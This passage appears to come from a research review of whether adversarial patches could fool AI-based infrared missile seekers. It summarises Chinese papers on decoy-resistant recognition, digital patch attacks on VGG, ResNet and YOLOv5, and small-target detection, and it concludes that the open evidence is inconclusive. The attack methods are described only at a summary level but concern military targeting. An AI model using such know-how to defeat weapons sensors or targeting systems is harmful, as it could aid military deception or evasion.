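Xᵢₜ is feature i in frame t, and its "parents" are the measurements it depends on. For example, the area of a region depends on its perimeter in the same frame and its area in the previous frame. P(C) is the probability of the class before any measurement. Suppose the two classes are equally likely beforehand, and the measurements have a probability of 0.02 if the region is an aircraft and 0.005 if it is a decoy. The probability that the region is an aircraft is then 80%.

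Linking frames improved recognition by about 3 percentage points over a network that treated each frame separately. The linked network did better in 27 of the 32 reported conditions, with rates from 91% to 97%. Overall, the software recognised the aircraft in 23,937 of 25,465 test images (94%) and mistook a decoy for an aircraft 617 times. Under the paper's formula, false alarms should be added to the denominator, which gives 92% if each image contains one aircraft.

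All the test images came from a simulator, as did the training data, with the same launch distance and altitude. The 94% therefore describes performance in simulated conditions similar to those in training. Zhang and colleagues say that performance over a whole engagement is not yet ideal and that they need a wider range of samples. The test also did not measure adversarial robustness in the sense of the patch trials. The simulated flares were separate hot objects that competed with the target, rather than changes to the target's own appearance, and nobody had optimised them against this classifier.

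Two surveys from 2025 cover interference with infrared seekers, but neither abstract mentions adversarial patches. *Analysis on Anti-Interference of Infrared Seeker in Complex Battlefield Environment* (Gao, Zhuang and Yao, 2025), from the Southwest Institute of Technical Physics in Chengdu, discusses clouds, smoke, point decoys, laser suppression and camouflage. "Camouflage" could include adversarial patches, but it more likely means ordinary paint, nets and coatings. *Study on Anti-Decoy Jamming Strategy of Infrared Guided Missile* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from an engineering institute in Shanghai and the Beijing Institute of Technology, covers only decoys.

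Research on partly hidden targets is closer to the patch problem. In *Aerial infrared target tracking in severe jamming using skeletal tracking technology*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues track a fighter mostly hidden behind a decoy by detecting its visible parts. This approach might also work when a patch covers one part, but the abstract only describes a test against decoys.

Neural networks have since become more common in this research. *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) uses features from a convolutional network, again with simulated images of fighters and decoys. *Infrared Anti-Jamming Method of Lightweight Airborne Air-to-Air Missile Based on YOLOv5s* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the small version of YOLOv5, a detector that several of the patch studies attacked. This makes the software in the two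 fields more alike than it was in 2022, but an existing patch might not work on the missile network, because retraining on aircraft changes the network's parameters.

TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* describes another lightweight model, which recognised simulated heat signatures of the F-22 and F-35 with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Flares reportedly failed to fool it, but nobody has shown that it works on real aircraft. A high score against flares also isn't evidence that the model would resist a pattern optimised against it. YOLOv3 scored well on ordinary pedestrians, for example, but the aerogel clothing still fooled it.

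### Papers between the two fields

*Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest in subject to missile seekers. It appeared in *Aero Weaponry*, a Chinese journal that also publishes reviews of air-to-air missiles. According to the abstract, earlier attacks perform poorly on small targets, make many changes that have no effect, and generate those changes inefficiently. Small targets also matter for seekers, so the subject would have interested the journal's usual readers.

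However, a remote sensing satellite or aircraft typically photographs the ground from a great distance, while a missile seeker closes in on one target and corrects its aim along the way. The study is therefore evidence that a Chinese weapons journal had published research on attacks against infrared detectors by 2022, but not that these attacks work on a weapon.

The 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology has the more military purpose, but its experiments are further from infrared guidance. The researchers used images from a contest that the National University of Defense Technology helped to organise, with 20 categories such as helicopters, main battle tanks and amphibious assault ships. They tried to make two image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, label these targets as civilian cars.

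The software adds a circular pattern to the image at a random position and angle. It uses the gradient to find changes that raise the score for "car" and lower the score for the correct category. With a pattern covering up to 60% of the image and changing each pixel by up to 60 grey levels, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 6.0%. According to the text, 38.2% of the targets were classified as the chosen category, but the table implies 42.5%.

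The drop in accuracy depended heavily on which network Yang and colleagues used to design the pattern. A pattern that covered a tenth of the image and changed pixels by at most 10 levels cut accuracy to 48% when designed on VGG, but only to 93% when designed on ResNet. The tables include no random pattern of the same size and strength, so they don't show how much of the drop to 48% came simply from disturbing a tenth of the image.

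Yang and colleagues also tested YOLOv5 on optical satellite images of ships, using patterns that covered less than 2% of the area of the detector's boxes. The patterns reduced AP from 39.7% to 16.8%. The detector was already poor before the attack, when it found only 34% of the ships at a threshold of 0.7. After the attack, it found 16%. All the tests were done in software, and the paper reports no trial with a thermal camera or a physical patch. It also cites none of the Chinese thermal studies.

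Other digital attacks do use infrared images. Dai and Jiang calculate a separate disturbance for each image, which can make Faster R-CNN misplace a target or report one that doesn't exist. They tested the attack on the FLIR street scenes. Osahor and Nasrabadi change only the part of the image that contains the target. Neither study shows how to produce the same changes with a real object's heat.

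In *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, Chen and Chu (2024) review digital and physical attacks on detectors on aircraft, drones and satellites. They work at the Aviation Industry Development Research Center of China in Beijing. They argue that aircraft carry limited computing equipment, so they need small detectors, which are more vulnerable.

Chen and Chu cite the Tsinghua bulbs as an example of an infrared threat. Their review shows that people in China's aviation industry know of the thermal attacks and take them seriously. But the Tsinghua trial didn't test detection from the air, so the bulb board isn't evidence about it.

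### Targets of a few pixels

The two fields would naturally overlap in work on detectors for very small targets, since a seeker's target first appears as a point. A review by Kou, Wang and colleagues, *单帧红外图像多尺度小目标检测技术综述*, compares seven classical detection methods with 15 based on deep learning. Several of these researchers work at PLA institutions, including the Shijiazhuang campus of the Army Engineering University, whose Nanjing researchers designed one of the insulation patches.

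In this field, "adversarial" usually refers to a way of training neural networks, rather than to someone trying to hide a target. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training them against each other improves both. In one method, the first network redraws the infrared image with only the targets left in. Another trains the detector to handle poor images by imitating the way heat and the camera degrade them.

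Published attacks on modern small-target detectors seem to be rare or nonexistent. These detectors find faint spots that differ from their surroundings and have little or no visible shape. The Chinese patches work by breaking up the shape of a body or a car, so their success can't be generalized to small-target detectors.

### Why the gap is hard to judge

Researchers who design adversarial patches need a detector they can download and retrain, but missile software is secret. Those who study missile seekers concentrate on the flares and lasers that aircraft already carry. *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms* (Huang, Zhang and Weng, 2025) lists robustness in complex environments among the field's unsolved problems, along with speed and learning from few examples. This concern covers real battlefield conditions broadly, and optimised patterns would be only a small part of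 it.

Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of published tests. Lu and colleagues say that research on countering the newer kinds of decoy is scarce or possibly classified, and the same could be true of tests with adversarial patterns. The open papers therefore don't establish whether these patterns would mislead a seeker.
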